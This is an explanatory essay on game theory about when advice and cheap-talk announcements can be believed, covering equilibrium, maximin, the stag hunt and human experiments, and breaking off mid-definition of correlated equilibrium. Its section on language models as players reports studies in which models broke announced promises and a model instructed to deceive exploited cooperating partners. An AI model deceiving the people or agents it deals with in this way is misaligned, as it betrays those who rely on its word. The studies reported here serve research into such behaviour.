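# Trust and information sharing in non-cooperative games: when a designer's advice can be believed

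## What a player must believe before following advice

Game theory is the study of decisions in which the best choice for one party depends on what other parties choose. Bidders at an auction, firms setting prices and drivers choosing a route home all face such decisions. Many of these games have a designer, an outside party with its own goal that sets the rules or decides what the players hear. For example, an auction house writes the bidding rules, and a navigation service decides which traffic reports drivers see. Designers often also tell players which strategy is best for them. This advice can be mathematically correct and still be bad for the player who follows it.

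American medical graduates get advice like this every year when they apply for hospital posts through the National Resident Matching Program, a clearinghouse that collects ranked lists and matches applicants to hospitals by algorithm. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, write that applicants "can confidently be advised" to rank the posts in their true order of preference, because the algorithm makes honest ranking their best strategy. Roth and a colleague designed the current version of the algorithm, so the advice comes from one of its designers. Few applicants will work through the algorithm themselves, so most have to decide whether to believe the advice.

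### The parts of a game

In a game, each player has a set of strategies. A strategy is a plan for every situation in which the player might have to act. Once everyone has chosen a strategy, each player receives a payoff, a number that measures how much that player likes the outcome. A player can also use a mixed strategy, which chooses among strategies at random, for example taking one with probability 2/5 and another with probability 3/5. The value of a mixed strategy is its expected payoff, the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

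A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the other players' given strategies. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the rest, so that no player gains by changing strategy alone. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one such equilibrium, provided players may randomize over their strategies.

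In a non-cooperative game, nobody can enforce a promise. Despite the name, the players need not be hostile, and two friends trying to meet in a crowded station are playing a non-cooperative game. Nash contrasted such games with those in which players talk and form coalitions that are "enforced by an umpire". Holt and Roth give the courts as an everyday example of an umpire.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much enforcement matters. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two arrested robbers each get a payoff of 3 if both stay silent and 2 if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose a lawyer advises both to stay silent, and both agree. They would do better if both kept the agreement than if both confessed, but each gets more by confessing, whether the other stays silent (4 instead of 3) or confesses (2 instead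 of 0). Without enforcement, neither has a reason to keep the agreement.

### Three things to believe

Holt and Roth make the general point that if an adviser tells every player what to do and the advice is not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to ignore it when the others obey. Equilibrium advice passes what they call an announcement test, meaning that if all the players announced their strategies at once, nobody would want to reconsider. For the same reason, they describe an equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement, one that each player wants to keep *if the others do*.

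That last condition causes problems, as illustrated by a small game that Aumann and Brandenburger use in work described below. Rowena picks a row and Colin picks a column, and each cell lists Rowena's payoff first.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (C, c) and (D, d) are equilibria, and an adviser tells Rowena to play C. If she thinks Colin will play c with probability *q*, her expected payoff is 2*q* from C and 1 − *q* from D, so C is at least as good as D only when *q* is at least 1/3. Even if the adviser has proved that (C, c) is an equilibrium, she can't infer anything about *q* from that proof.

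So Rowena has to believe three things before she acts:

1. The game is as the adviser describes it.
2. The adviser produced the advice in the way it claims.
3. The other players will do their part.

An error about the game shifts the threshold. If (D, d) really pays Rowena 5 instead of 1, she should want *q* to be at least 5/7 before playing C. The second belief is that the adviser worked out an equilibrium and gave Colin the matching half. The adviser might instead have made a mistake, told Colin to play d, or taken money from someone who profits when the two players fail to coordinate. The third belief is that Colin will follow his advice. He may not have heard it, or may doubt that Rowena will follow hers. His threshold is also 1/3, so each player is partly guessing what the other expects.

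These beliefs come in degrees. A listener's probabilities before hearing a message are the prior, and the probabilities afterwards are the posterior. Suppose Rowena's prior probability that Colin plays c is 1/4. Without advice she should play D, which gives her an expected payoff of 3/4, against 1/2 for C. To raise her probability to the 1/3 she needs to play C, the adviser's message only has to be one and a half times as likely when Colin is going to play c as when he is not. A moderately reliable adviser could meet that requirement. But a message that the adviser would have sent whatever Colin was going to play leaves her at 1/4, however confident it sounds.

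The second belief often supplies the evidence for the third, though the two can come apart. An honest adviser may be dealing with a stubborn Colin. There is also an objection, due to Aumann, to the idea that agreeing on an equilibrium is enough. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* reports the argument: a non-binding agreement on the equilibrium that is best for everyone will not always enforce itself, because a player may want the other to keep it whatever that player privately intends. (The stag hunt is the standard example.)

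### How much knowledge an equilibrium takes

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, examine what players must know to reach equilibrium without an adviser. They begin with an easy case, in which each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen. "Rational" here means only that a player maximises expected payoff given their beliefs. The players' choices then form an equilibrium, because each player is responding as well as possible to the others' actual choices.

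Usually, though, players do not know each other's choices. Each has a conjecture, a set of probabilities over what the other will do. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that, in a two-player game, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if the players' payoffs, rationality, and conjectures are mutually known. Something is mutually known if each player assigns it probability 1, even if neither knows that the other does.

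The proof starts with any action of Rowena's that Colin thinks possible. Colin knows that she is rational, knows her payoffs, and knows what she expects of him, so this action must be a best response to her expectations. The same is true of any action of Colin's that Rowena thinks possible. The two conjectures, read as mixed strategies, are therefore best responses to each other.

Mutual knowledge of payoffs corresponds to the first belief in the list above, held by both sides, and rationality and conjectures together correspond to the third. The second has no counterpart, because the theorem does not depend on how the players got their knowledge. They might get it from advice. If an adviser names (C, c) in front of both players, and each can see that the other believes it, then each knows what the other expects. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest another way, in which a car buyer knows what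 the salesman expects of her because she has seen the same statistics on customers' bargaining as he has. They add that they do not want to make too much of the story.

The theorem supports an adviser less than it may appear to. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident while knowing very little. Meeting the conditions also does not guarantee a good equilibrium. In one of the paper's illustrations, Rowena and Colin are both rational and each knows what the other will do, yet they play (D, d) and get 1 each, while Rowena assigns probability 1/2 to Colin's being irrational. The framework describes how players' actions relate to their beliefs, but gives them no reason to hold those beliefs. Most decisions also require less than certainty, as Rowena's threshold of 1/3 shows.

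With three or more players, the conditions are much stronger. The players need a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because their information differs. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. One of the paper's examples shows what can go wrong without these conditions. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails with equal probability. Rowena wants the coins to match, and Colin wants them to differ. A third player, Matt, can take a sure 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if he is right and nothing if he is wrong. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt should take the sure 2. But Matt can correctly believe that each player shows heads half the time and still think that their coins match three times in four. He then values the bet at 2.25,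 so he rationally takes it.

An adviser with several listeners has to decide how their actions are correlated as well as what each one does. This is the idea behind correlated equilibrium, in which a single lottery picks everyone's recommendation. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, a critical survey, concludes that epistemic justifications of Nash equilibrium are unsatisfactory, partly because of doubts about the common prior.

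### The zero-sum exception

A listener doesn't need most of these beliefs in a two-player zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins, the other loses. Here are Row's payoffs in such a game; Column's are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 |

Suppose Row plays top with probability *p*. Row's expected payoff is 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 against left and −*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p* against right. At *p* = 2/5, both equal 1/5, so Column cannot lower Row's expected payoff, even by mixing. At any other *p*, Row expects less than 1/5 against one of Column's moves. For example, Row expects 0 against right at *p* = 1/2 and 0 against left at *p* = 1/3.

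A maximin strategy makes a player's worst case as good as possible, and the payoff it guarantees is the player's security level. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in a passage quoted in Ismail's *Maximin equilibrium* (2014), described this level as what a player can get "irrespective of what his opponent does", even if the opponent is trying to inflict a loss. Column can hold Row to the same 1/5, whatever Row does, by playing left with probability 2/5. The two figures match because, by von Neumann's 1928 theorem, which the University of British Columbia's *Minmax and Maxmin* sets out, every equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game pays each player exactly their security level.

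Row can safely follow the advice "play top two times in five" even if it comes from Column, who has every reason to mislead Row, because Row can work out the average payoff against left and against right and confirm the guarantee of 1/5. Row doesn't need the second and third beliefs, and the first reduces to a belief about Row's own payoffs. Row does have to keep the coin hidden, because the guarantee is an average over its tosses. An opponent who saw how it landed could answer top with right and bottom with left, and take 1 from Row every time.

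Other advice from Column fails the same check. Column might urge Row to always play top, since that row contains the 2. If Row agrees, Column plays right and Row gets −1.

Row is in a worse position if someone else tosses the coin. Suppose an adviser offers to run the lottery and privately tell Row the result. An honest adviser says "top" two times in five. A crooked one, working for Column, always says "top", and Column then plays right. If Row starts with a 1/10 prior that the adviser is crooked, hearing "top" raises it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 0.22. If the adviser is honest and Column plays the equilibrium mixture, top and bottom both give Row an expected payoff of 1/5, so disobeying does no harm. If the adviser is crooked, top gives −1 and bottom gives 1. Bottom is therefore strictly better, even if the prior is one in a million. But if Row always did the opposite, Column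 could exploit that just as easily after noticing it. Row's safe option is to toss the coin in private, which guarantees an expected payoff of 1/5.

### Why other games have no such floor

Row's 1/5 depends only on Row's payoffs, so Row could secure it whatever Column wanted. What is special about zero-sum games is that the safe strategy is also the equilibrium strategy. In other games an adviser who recommends an equilibrium may be recommending something quite unsafe. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests…*, discuss an example from the game theorist John Harsanyi:

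| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **y** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, Row plays x with probability 4/5, Column plays x with probability 1/2, and Row's expected payoff is 3/2. But if Column plays y for certain, Row's equilibrium strategy yields 2/5. Row's maximin strategy, playing x with probability 1/4, yields 3/2 whatever Column does.

The difference comes from how the 4/5 is calculated. In an equilibrium like this one, Row's probabilities must make Column indifferent between x and y, or Column would not mix, so they depend only on Column's payoffs. In the zero-sum game, Column's payoffs were Row's with the sign flipped, so a mixture that made Column indifferent also gave Row the same expected payoff whether Column played x or y. Here, Row's expected payoff depends on which action Column plays. Yet Column expects 8/5 from either action when Row follows the advice,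 so Column could play y every time without lowering its expected payoff and has no incentive to act as Row's third belief requires.

The first belief is now also more demanding, because Row needs to know Column's payoffs. Suppose the adviser says the top-left cell pays Column 1, but it actually pays 0. Row can't detect this error by checking Row's own payoffs. Against Row's 4/5, Column expects 4/5 from x and 8/5 from y, so Column plays y and Row gets 0.4.

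Ignoring advisers and playing maximin is a respectable choice in games like Harsanyi's, where maximin guarantees as much as the equilibrium gives, but a small change to the game can undermine it. Ismail reports that Harsanyi favored maximin in such games, and that Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend but found maximin preferable. Ismail then takes a similar game, in which the equilibrium gives the players 3 and 4 and maximin guarantees the same amounts, and adds one strategy for each player. A player who uses the new strategy gets 0 if the other plays an original strategy, and the other's payoff falls slightly. The old equilibrium survives because neither player would give up 3 or 4 to get 0, but the most either player can now guarantee is 0. Every finite game has a security level, but it may be so low that a player who refuses to trust anyone gives up nearly everything the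 game had to offer.

The problem is harder still when a game has several equilibria. Nash showed that in two-player zero-sum games, the players can take their strategies from different equilibria and the result is still an equilibrium. In other games, combining strategies this way can fail badly. Facebook AI's *Pluribus: first AI to beat pros in 6-player poker* gives the example of the Lemonade Stand game, in which players each pick a spot on a ring and want to be far from the others. There are infinitely many ways to space the players evenly, and each is an equilibrium. If each player works out an equilibrium independently, the spots they choose are unlikely to be evenly spaced.

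Hargreaves Heap and Seven illustrate the problem with a two-player game that has two equilibria. One pays Row 4 and Column 2, and the other pays Row 3 and Column 5. If each player chooses between their two equilibrium strategies at random, they mismatch half the time and get nothing, so each averages 1.75. Either could have guaranteed 2 by playing maximin. An adviser whom both players believed could prevent the mismatches by naming one equilibrium to both. If the adviser named the second, Row would get 3 instead of an average of 1.75, but Row would have preferred the first and might reasonably question whether the adviser was impartial.

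## Announcing your own strategy to an opponent

Before Rowena followed her adviser, she had to believe that Colin would do his part. Colin could tell her that he will. Economists would call his message cheap talk, meaning that sending it does not itself change anyone's payoff, it does not commit him to anything, and Rowena cannot check it. The message can still be worth hearing, because a speaker who misleads a partner may suffer from the partner's mistake. Whether Rowena should believe Colin depends on what he would gain if she believed him and he then did something else.

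### Aumann's argument

Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Catching a stag takes both of them. A hunter who goes after rabbits does slightly better if the other does not. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting rabbits are equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first. If Calliope thinks that Artemis will hunt stag with probability *p*, she expects 9*p* from stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + *p* from rabbits, so stag is at least as good only when *p* is 7/8 or more. (Rowena needed only 1/3.) The threshold is high because Calliope loses 7 if she wrongly trusts Artemis but only 1 if she wrongly doubts her.

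Now let Artemis send one message before they set out: "I will hunt stag." Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that talk of this kind should change nothing. His argument runs as follows:

1. The message is free, and Artemis pays no penalty for breaking her word.
2. Artemis gains if Calliope hunts stag, whatever Artemis does herself. She gets 9 instead of 0 if she is hunting stag, and 8 instead of 7 if she is hunting rabbits.
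3. So if the message makes Calliope at all more likely to hunt stag, Artemis wants to send it whichever animal she is after.
4. Calliope can work this out. She expects to hear the message in either case, so it tells her nothing about Artemis's plan.
5. Her probability stays where it was, and she does what she would have done in silence.

An agreement to hunt stag therefore "conveys no information about what the players will do", as Aumann put it. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes this claim and then tests it. Calliope making the same promise in return doesn't help, since she too would make it whatever she intended.

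Suppose Calliope's prior is that Artemis is equally likely to hunt stag or rabbits. To raise the probability of stag to 7/8, Calliope needs a message that Artemis is seven times as likely to send when she plans to hunt stag as when she plans to hunt rabbits. If Artemis always announces stag when she plans to hunt it, she can announce it at most one time in seven when she plans to hunt rabbits. Aumann's Artemis announces stag whatever she plans, so the ratio is 1 and Calliope's probability stays at 1/2.

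The argument depends on the one extra unit in step 2 that Artemis gains when she hunts rabbits and Calliope does not. If a rabbit hunter always got 7, Artemis would have no reason to lie when she planned to hunt rabbits, because Calliope's choice would not affect her payoff. The argument would then fail, although the two games would look almost the same to the players.

### Messages that commit and messages that signal

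*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for an announcement. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, which means that the announced action and the listener's best response to it form a Nash equilibrium. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. Artemis's message is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits. It is not self-signalling, because she would like Calliope to believe it even when it is false.

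Some announcements pass both tests easily. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Susan and Roberto want to eat together but are leaving in separate cars. The town has three good restaurants and a poor diner at the railway station. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." If she is going there, she wants Roberto to know it, and if she is going elsewhere, she doesn't want him to think so. Her announcement helps even if the town has a convention of meeting at the station when nobody has named a place. Following that convention silently gets them a payoff of 1 each at the diner, while her announcement gets them 3 each.

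The battle of the sexes adds some conflict. Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but Pat prefers the opera and Chris prefers a prize fight. If they are together, each gets 2 at their own favourite and 1 at the other's, and both get nothing if they are apart. Pat's announcement "I'm going to the opera" passes both tests, since if Pat were really going to the fight, Pat would want Chris there too. If only Pat can speak, Chris should believe the announcement and go to the opera, even though Pat made it to get the outcome Pat prefers.

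When both players speak at once, Pat may say "opera" and Chris "fight", and two credible messages then leave them without an agreed plan. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) showed that talk brings only partial coordination in games like this. It assumed that players carry out their announcements when these match and otherwise fall back on the mixed equilibrium. With the payoffs above and no talk, each player expects 2/3, and they end up together four times in nine. With one round of simultaneous announcements, each player names their own favourite four times in five, they end up together about 62% of the time, and each expects 14/15. More rounds of talk push each player's expected payoff towards 1, which is what either could have had by giving in at the start. Farrell and Rabin report a more general result that, with enough rounds of talk, each player's expected payoff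 in every plausible equilibrium is at least what they would get in the other's favourite equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, talking does not help the robbers cooperate. Even after they talk, confessing is better for each robber whatever the other does, so a robber who promises to stay silent has no reason to keep the promise but would still like the other to believe it.

| Game | Announcement | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
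|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a restaurant | "I'm off to Eatery 2" | yes | yes |
| Battle of the sexes | "I'm going to the opera" | yes | yes |
| Stag hunt | "I will hunt stag" | yes | no |
| Prisoner's dilemma | "I will stay silent" | no | no |

Farrell and Rabin hold that a credible message must at least be self-committing, but whether that is enough remains an open question. Suppose one of two competing firms says to the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If each firm would answer cheating with a return to full competition, and both care enough about future profits, the proposal is self-committing. But it is not self-signalling, because either firm gains when its rival cuts output, whatever it intends to do itself. By Aumann's reasoning, such proposals should be harmless. Antitrust law does not treat them that way, and Farrell and Rabin think the experimental evidence generally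 supports the law.

### Babbling

Even a message that passes both tests can go unbelieved. Suppose Roberto ignores everything Susan says. She then has no reason to match her words to her plans, and if her words have nothing to do with her plans, he is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Adding talk to a game therefore never removes an equilibrium. Whatever the two hunters say to each other, both hunting rabbits is still an equilibrium.

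Farrell and Rabin don't think babbling is a sensible prediction when the speaker has no motive to lie. They think people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. People who refuse to start there tend to have trouble coordinating with others. The payoffs don't guarantee that people use language this way, so Farrell and Rabin have to assume it. Their assumption implies that a listener may disbelieve a message but will still understand it.

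Aumann's claim about the stag hunt still holds under this assumption. The babbling equilibrium shows only that Calliope *may* ignore Artemis, whereas Aumann argues that she *should*, even though she understands the message.

### Whether the plan or the message comes first

Farrell replied to Aumann in 1988 that it depends on when the speaker makes up her mind. If she chooses her move first and her message afterwards, he found Aumann's criticism "compelling". If she chooses the message first, "matters are rather unclear". (Charness quotes both remarks.)

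Suppose Artemis has already packed her rabbit traps when she speaks to Calliope. She then has a plan that she may want to hide, and step 3 of Aumann's argument applies in full. But if she hasn't decided yet, she has no plan to hide. She says "stag" and then considers whether Calliope believed her. If she is at least 7/8 sure that Calliope will now hunt stag, her own best choice is to hunt stag too, and the announcement comes true because Calliope believed it.

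Conversely, if Artemis expects Calliope to dismiss the message, she should hunt rabbits, and Calliope is right to dismiss it. Charness calls both views internally consistent, which seems correct. Farrell's reply shows that talk can succeed when the speaker is undecided, but it gives Calliope no reason to expect that it will.

*Believing when Credible* (Schlag and Vida, 2015) formally models how the timing of an announcement affects what it conveys. The listener believes the speaker whenever there is an equilibrium in which the speaker always tells the truth. In Aumann's game, both players then hunt stag if the speaker talks before choosing, but talk after a hidden choice conveys nothing, as Farrell thought. However, the model rules out babbling by assumption, so it shows what follows from the listener's willingness to believe without explaining that willingness.

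In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling explain the credibility of an announcement by the listener's uncertainty about how calculating the speaker is. They use the level-k model, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they think. Level-0 players act at random and mean what they say. Players at each higher level assume that everyone else is exactly one level below them. Players also have a slight preference for telling the truth, which matters only when they would gain nothing by lying.

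A level-1 Artemis expects Calliope to ignore the message and choose at random. Stag is then worth 4.5 on average and rabbits 7.5, so Artemis hunts rabbits and says so, because she has nothing to gain by lying. A level-1 Calliope believes the message and chooses the same animal. A level-2 Artemis expects that response, so she says "stag" and hunts stag, which is worth 9 to her when Calliope also hunts stag, while rabbits would be worth 8. A level-2 Calliope is surprised to hear "stag", because she expected a level-1 speaker. She concludes that the speaker must be unsophisticated and telling the truth, so she hunts stag too. Whenever both hunters reason at level 2 or higher, they catch the stag, although the message is still not self-signalling.

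Crawford (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, makes the related objection that Aumann's argument assumes the players' beliefs have already settled on one equilibrium, when the hunters' difficulty is that they don't know what to expect from each other. Few people in that position would be certain that a promise has no effect on the other player.

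In 1996, Farrell and Rabin conceded the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that cheap talk "will do a good deal" to get the hunters to choose the stag, a prediction that experimenters could test.

### Two experiments that disagree

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester to play one of two games for money. In both games, a player who chose Red got 1,000 points if the other player also chose Red, and nothing otherwise. In the flat game, Blue gave 800 points whatever the other player did. In the Aumann game, Blue gave 900 points if the other player chose Red and 700 if the other chose Blue, so a player who meant to choose Blue still wanted the other to choose Red. The confidence a player needs that the other will choose Red before choosing it too is similar in the two games, at 4/5 in the flat game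 and 7/8 in the Aumann game.

Each person played ten rounds by computer, with a new opponent every time. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose…" at the same time, and the instructions made clear that they did not have to make the choice they had stated.

Without talk, people played the two games almost identically. Most chose Blue, and both players chose Red in only 2% of plays of the flat game and 5.5% of plays of the Aumann game. Talk raised the rate to 70% in the flat game but only to 18.5% in the Aumann game. People made similar announcements in both games, mostly Red, but those who announced Red went on to choose it 87% of the time in the flat game and 45% of the time in the Aumann game. When both players had announced Red, both chose it on 137 of 148 occasions (93%) in the flat game and on 32 of 130 (25%) in the Aumann game.

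Three quarters of the players who broke their word in the flat game had the excuse that they were responding to an opponent who had announced Blue, compared with only about a quarter in the Aumann game. Talk also did some harm in the Aumann game, where the share of plays in which one player chose Red and the other Blue rose from 27% to 47%. In those plays, the player who chose Red got nothing.

A third game showed that credible announcements don't always lead players to the best outcome. Blue paid 900 if both players chose it and 700 if the other player chose Red, so players wanted to be believed only when they were telling the truth. They mostly kept their agreements. But about half of the announcements were for Blue, and pairs largely used their messages to settle on 900 each when they could have had 1,000 each by both choosing Red. Players may have thought Red wasn't worth the risk when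 they could get 900 from Blue.

Charness ran his experiment in Barcelona with 252 people, mostly students, and got a very different result. He used three versions of the stag hunt, and Aumann's argument applies to all of them. Only one player in each pair sent a message, by marking "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B", where B meant hunting stag. Senders announced stag 95% of the time and kept their word in 94% of those cases. Both players hunted stag in 86% of plays, compared with 16% when nobody could send a message.

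Two further treatments help to explain why. In one, senders had to record their move before writing the message, and the receivers knew this. Farrell thought Aumann was right about this order. Senders still announced stag 82% of the time but had chosen it in only 57% of those cases, and joint stag hunting fell to 38%. Results varied widely among the six groups that played this version. Two hunted stag almost throughout, two soon gave it up almost entirely, and two were still mixed after ten periods. On the most cautious statistical test, the results differed from those of the ordinary treatment but not from those with no messages.

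The other treatment was a prisoner's dilemma, which Charness included to check whether people simply felt bound by what they had written. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept only about one promise in ten, and receivers rarely trusted them.

| Experiment | Who announces | Efficient play without talk | Efficient play with talk | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, flat game | both players | 2% | 70% | 87% |
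| Clark and colleagues, Aumann game | both players | 5.5% | 18.5% | 45% |
| Charness, stag hunts | one player | 16% | 86% | 94% |
| Charness, move chosen before message | one player | 13% | 38% | 57% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | one player | not run | 2% | 10% |

The "promises kept" column counts only announcements of the risky or cooperative action.

The payoffs do not explain why the Manchester and Barcelona results differ. Charness reran the Aumann game with the Manchester payoffs and his own one-way message slips, and 84% of plays were efficient. All 120 messages announced the risky action, and senders then played it 107 times.

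One possible explanation is that two-way talk makes a promise harder to interpret. A Manchester player heard a promise just after making an identical one, which may have been a reminder of how easy it was to make. But two-way talk isn't worse in general. Cooper and colleagues had earlier studied the flat game in *Communication in coordination games*, and Charness reports that they found efficient play in 53% of the later rounds with one-way messages and 90% with two-way messages. If two-way talk made promises less effective in Manchester, it must have done so in combination with the motive to lie. Another possible explanation is that a slip of paper carries more weight than a keystroke, although the prisoner's dilemma results show that it carries little when the temptation is strong. Charness also suggests that the two groups of students may have held different beliefs about what other people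 would believe, but he draws no definite conclusion.

The last suggestion fits the numbers well. With the Manchester payoffs, a listener needs to be 87.5% sure that the other player will choose Red, the risky action, before choosing it too. In Barcelona, senders kept their word 89% of the time, which made the risky action worth about 892 points and the safe one 878. In Manchester, when both players had announced Red, the other player followed through only half the time, so Red was worth about 496 points and Blue, the safe action, about 799. Listeners were therefore right to believe announcements in Barcelona, though by a narrow margin, and right to doubt them in Manchester. Each group's expectations about its own members were roughly correct, as one would expect if belief and disbelief can both sustain themselves.

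Neither experiment supports Aumann's conclusion in its strict form. Even in Manchester, talk made people significantly more likely to choose Red. But the motive to lie that Aumann identified can clearly weaken a promise, and a listener can't tell how much from the payoffs alone.

The wording of the message may also matter. Clark and colleagues suggest comparing "I intend to choose Red" with "I want you to choose Red". The two are equivalent on Aumann's reasoning, because a promise that everyone would make amounts to a request, but people who care about keeping their word might treat them differently. Crawford reports that players coordinate much better when they can write freely than when they must pick from a fixed list of phrases. Free writing lets them acknowledge the risk and explain why they think it is worth taking.

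### Language models as players

Since 2025, several groups have run similar games between large language models. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a stag hunt together. Letting each model broadcast a single word before acting raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested how language models respond to a liar in a four-player stag hunt. Each player gets 10 points if all four hunt stag. A player who hunts hare gets 3 regardless, and one who hunts stag without full support gets nothing. With no liar, all four hunted stag in 77% of rounds. The researchers then programmed one player always to say "stag" and hunt hare. This made group success impossible, since one defector spoils the hunt. The other three players hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43%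 in the second and 38% in the fifth. Some models, such as Mixtral and DeepSeek, usually gave up on the stag for good after the first betrayal. Others, including Qwen and Llama, kept trying and averaged 0.45 points a round, against 2.42 for those that had switched.

This liar had nothing to gain, since hare pays 3 whatever the others do. The game resembles Manchester's flat game in that respect. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, studied a liar who stood to gain. They gave copies of one small model different instructions and had them play repeated games. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a copy told to deceive broke 84% of its promises to cooperate, while a copy told only to maximise its payoff broke 1.1%. The deceiver's partners could retaliate, and both sides ended up defecting.

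In a four-player game with a shared resource, three cooperators could not exclude a lone deceiver. The deceiver earned 3.76 a round when nobody could talk and 7.13 when everyone could, while each cooperator's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38.

Some evidence suggests that models respond to talk without much regard for the incentives behind it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small open models in four repeated two-player games, including the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Messages cut the rate at which players changed their action between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9% and raised joint cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points in every game. Charness's students, by contrast, had cooperated in the stag hunt but almost never in the prisoner's dilemma. The comparison is rough because the models faced the same partner for ten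 rounds while the students kept changing partners, and a continuing relationship can give even a prisoner's dilemma player a reason to keep a promise.

How often larger models do what they announced depends more on the game. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of five players, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each player wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted. When all five players were copies of the same model, the share of broken announcements ranged from 0% (Claude, in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group) to 98.6% (Llama, in a game about avoiding a crowded bar). GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its announcements in the lowest-effort game and 96.7% in a game where diners split a restaurant bill and each is tempted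 to order the expensive meal.

In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the private plan already described the deviation more than 90% of the time. These players had a move in mind before they spoke, the case where Farrell accepted Aumann's criticism. The researchers encouraged this by asking for the plan first, and a written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its decision.

Players sometimes broke their announcements without trying to exploit anyone. In the restaurant game, the Llama players announced the expensive meal, ordered the cheap one almost every time, and earned more than the equilibrium payoff. A listener who had learned to expect the opposite of what Llama announced would have predicted its behaviour very well. But the same rule would fail with another model, and when Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some treated announcements as commitments and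 others as cheap talk. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and were still there in the tenth.

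## Recommendations from a neutral third party

A player's promise is hard to trust because the player usually gains from being believed. A mediator, a third party that advises the players but has no move in the game, may have no such stake. *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light* (Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two drivers who approach a crossing and cannot see each other. Each would rather go than wait, and the worst outcome is that both go. A traffic light that shows green to one driver and red to the other solves their problem without enforcement, because the driver facing the red light expects the other to go, so stopping is the best choice.

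Each driver can work out from their own traffic light what the other driver sees. Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that a mediator can sometimes help the players more by leaving each of them partly unsure of what the others have been told.

### A lottery over recommendations

In the game of Chicken, Rowena and Colin drive towards each other, and each decides whether to go straight or swerve. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, use these payoffs, with Rowena's first:

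| | Colin: straight | Colin: swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: straight** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **Rowena: swerve** | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

The game has two equilibria in which one player goes straight and the other swerves. In a third, each goes straight with probability 2/5. Going straight is then worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, and swerving is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 7, which is also 5.4. The players crash 16% of the time. They could instead toss a coin in public to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 6 on average. Each would get 7 if both always swerved, but a player who expects the other to swerve can get 9 by going straight.

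Now suppose a mediator picks one of three outcomes, each with probability 1/3: only Rowena swerves, only Colin swerves, or both do. The mediator tells each player privately what to do and says nothing about the other's instruction. If both obey, each expects a payoff of (3 + 9 + 7)/3, or 6 1/3, which is more than the coin toss gives them.

If Rowena hears "straight", she knows that Colin has heard "swerve", so she gets 9 by obeying and 7 by swerving. If she hears "swerve", Colin is equally likely to have heard either instruction. Obeying is then worth (3 + 7)/2 = 5, and going straight is worth (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5. She should obey in both cases, and so should Colin, whose position is the same.

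A lottery with this property is a correlated equilibrium. Its defining condition, obedience, is that no player can gain by switching away from any recommended action, provided the others obey. For Rowena, this means that for every action *a* the mediator might recommend and every alternative *a*′,

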